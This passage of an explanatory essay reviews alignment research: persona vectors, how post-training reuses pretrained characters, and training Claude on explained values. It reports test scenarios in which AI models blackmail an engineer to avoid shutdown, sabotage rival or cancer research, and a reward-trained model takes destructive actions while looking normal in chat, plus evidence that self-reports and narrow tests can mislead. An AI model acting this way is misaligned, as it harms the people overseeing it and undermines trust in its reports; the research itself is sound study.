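Later researchers used a similar method on language models and found patterns of internal activity, known as persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. Strengthening a pattern makes the model show more of the corresponding trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the patterns form early in pretraining and still affect the model in the same way after post-training. Researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls the broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. It is also active when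 the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Unlike the maze solver, which had to acquire its goals from reward, a language model already has representations of many traits before its first reward. This is good evidence that post-training reuses what the model learned from text, though reward may sometimes add something too.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reward can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, since programs that started with random weights have learned to play chess better than any human without training on human games. They still expect post-training to rely mostly on existing characters, because adapting a character is simpler than building a new source of goals. They think this may change as companies train models with rewards for longer, but they had not seen their account become less useful in 2025, when such training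 grew substantially.

They also describe how training could give a model a new aim without replacing its characters. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, until one of them holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

One of their experiments suggests that post-training can affect more than the Assistant's own text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide the Assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the model consistently favored the outcome the Assistant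 would prefer, while the same model before post-training usually favored neither outcome by much. The preference might belong to a character that the model was now simulating more widely, or to something outside any character, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The persona account is also difficult to refute, because human writing contains so many characters that almost any behaviour will fit one of them. Marks and colleagues attribute some very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to play its character. That explanation is reasonable, but it is another way to fit the account to results that would otherwise count against it. The evidence that reward had created an aim would be stronger if the aim closely matched what developers had rewarded and no character in the training text was likely to have it.

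### Teaching the reasons for a rule

If the same action can teach different lessons, developers have a reason to explain the lesson they intend. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and gives reasons as well as rules. Anthropic uses the document in training. It is an attempt to pass on values by explanation, as a father does when he tells his daughter why the family doesn't eat pork instead of only frowning when she eats it.

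The best evidence that this can work comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional situations where an AI could pursue a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down or by sabotaging a rival AI's research. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to act unethically in similar situations. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI was more likely to explain its decision by citing its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

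They then tried examples in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These were much less like the test, so improvement would be better evidence that the model had learned something general. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the best examples of resisting temptation. The quality of the advice mattered, though, because the rate of misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

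Documents about the constitution also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% when combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from such documents lasted through later training with rewards.

These results show that examples with good explanations can teach much more than examples of good behaviour alone. They are weaker evidence that the reasons themselves cause the difference, because the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways. A clearer test would keep the AI's decisions the same but replace its reasons with irrelevant or mistaken ones. If the reasons matter, most of the benefit should disappear.

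Baines and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used reading to fill gaps in a model's training examples. They trained models on examples of five of the Charter's seven clauses and covered the other two only in documents. Reading about the Charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing an AI applying them. They also invented a version of Python with unusual rules. Training models on examples of four of these rules made them less likely to follow four others that they had only read about.

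Neither the Charter nor the invented Python closely resembles a moral education. A programmer can't work out one arbitrary rule of a language from another, even with a good explanation of the first. The reasons in Claude's constitution are supposed to connect cases, so that a model that understands why it shouldn't deceive a user can also see why it shouldn't sabotage a colleague's work. This might explain why Anthropic's results were better, but so could differences in the models, the documents or the tests.

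### Stated values and conduct

The 164 contrary examples changed which crews the Charter reader hired, but in conversation it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as the model that followed them 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues compare this to a Claude model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get reward, yet seemed just like an ordinary model in chat tests.

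Stated and enacted values can also differ without any such training. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on 3,000 dilemmas based on real life and also measured which values the models endorsed. The models made almost identical decisions, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, but the values they endorsed were only weakly related to those their decisions expressed. The relationship was also weak among the human participants, though people differed much more from one another. A person's answers to a questionnaire are therefore also a weak guide to the values their choices express.

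Models may not describe their own tendencies accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models in how many of 100 similar situations they would take a particular action, and concluded that their self-reports are generic. A questionnaire may therefore show how a model describes AI assistants in general, and miss what is distinctive about that model. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) adds that multiple-choice questions, and prompts that mention the values at stake, are poorly suited to finding gaps between values and actions in open conversation.

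Much of the evidence for the lasting influence of pretraining has this limitation. Tice et al. and Minder et al. used two-option dilemmas, partly because their models were too small for more realistic tasks. Christian et al. scored single words, and Bhatia et al. classified opinions. The results on conduct are more mixed. Kutasov et al. found large improvements when models could act on their decisions with software tools, but OpenAI's researchers found no clear improvement from midtraining in more realistic chats and agent tasks.

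Even tests of behavior can mislead if they resemble the training too closely. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail test, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without them.

A model's name can also affect its behavior. When Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to sabotage cancer research, it behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it called the AI Claude. They suggest that without the name, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. A shard theorist could reply that the habits a model learns in post-training are most active in situations like those where it learned them, and that this model was called Claude in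 nearly all of those situations.
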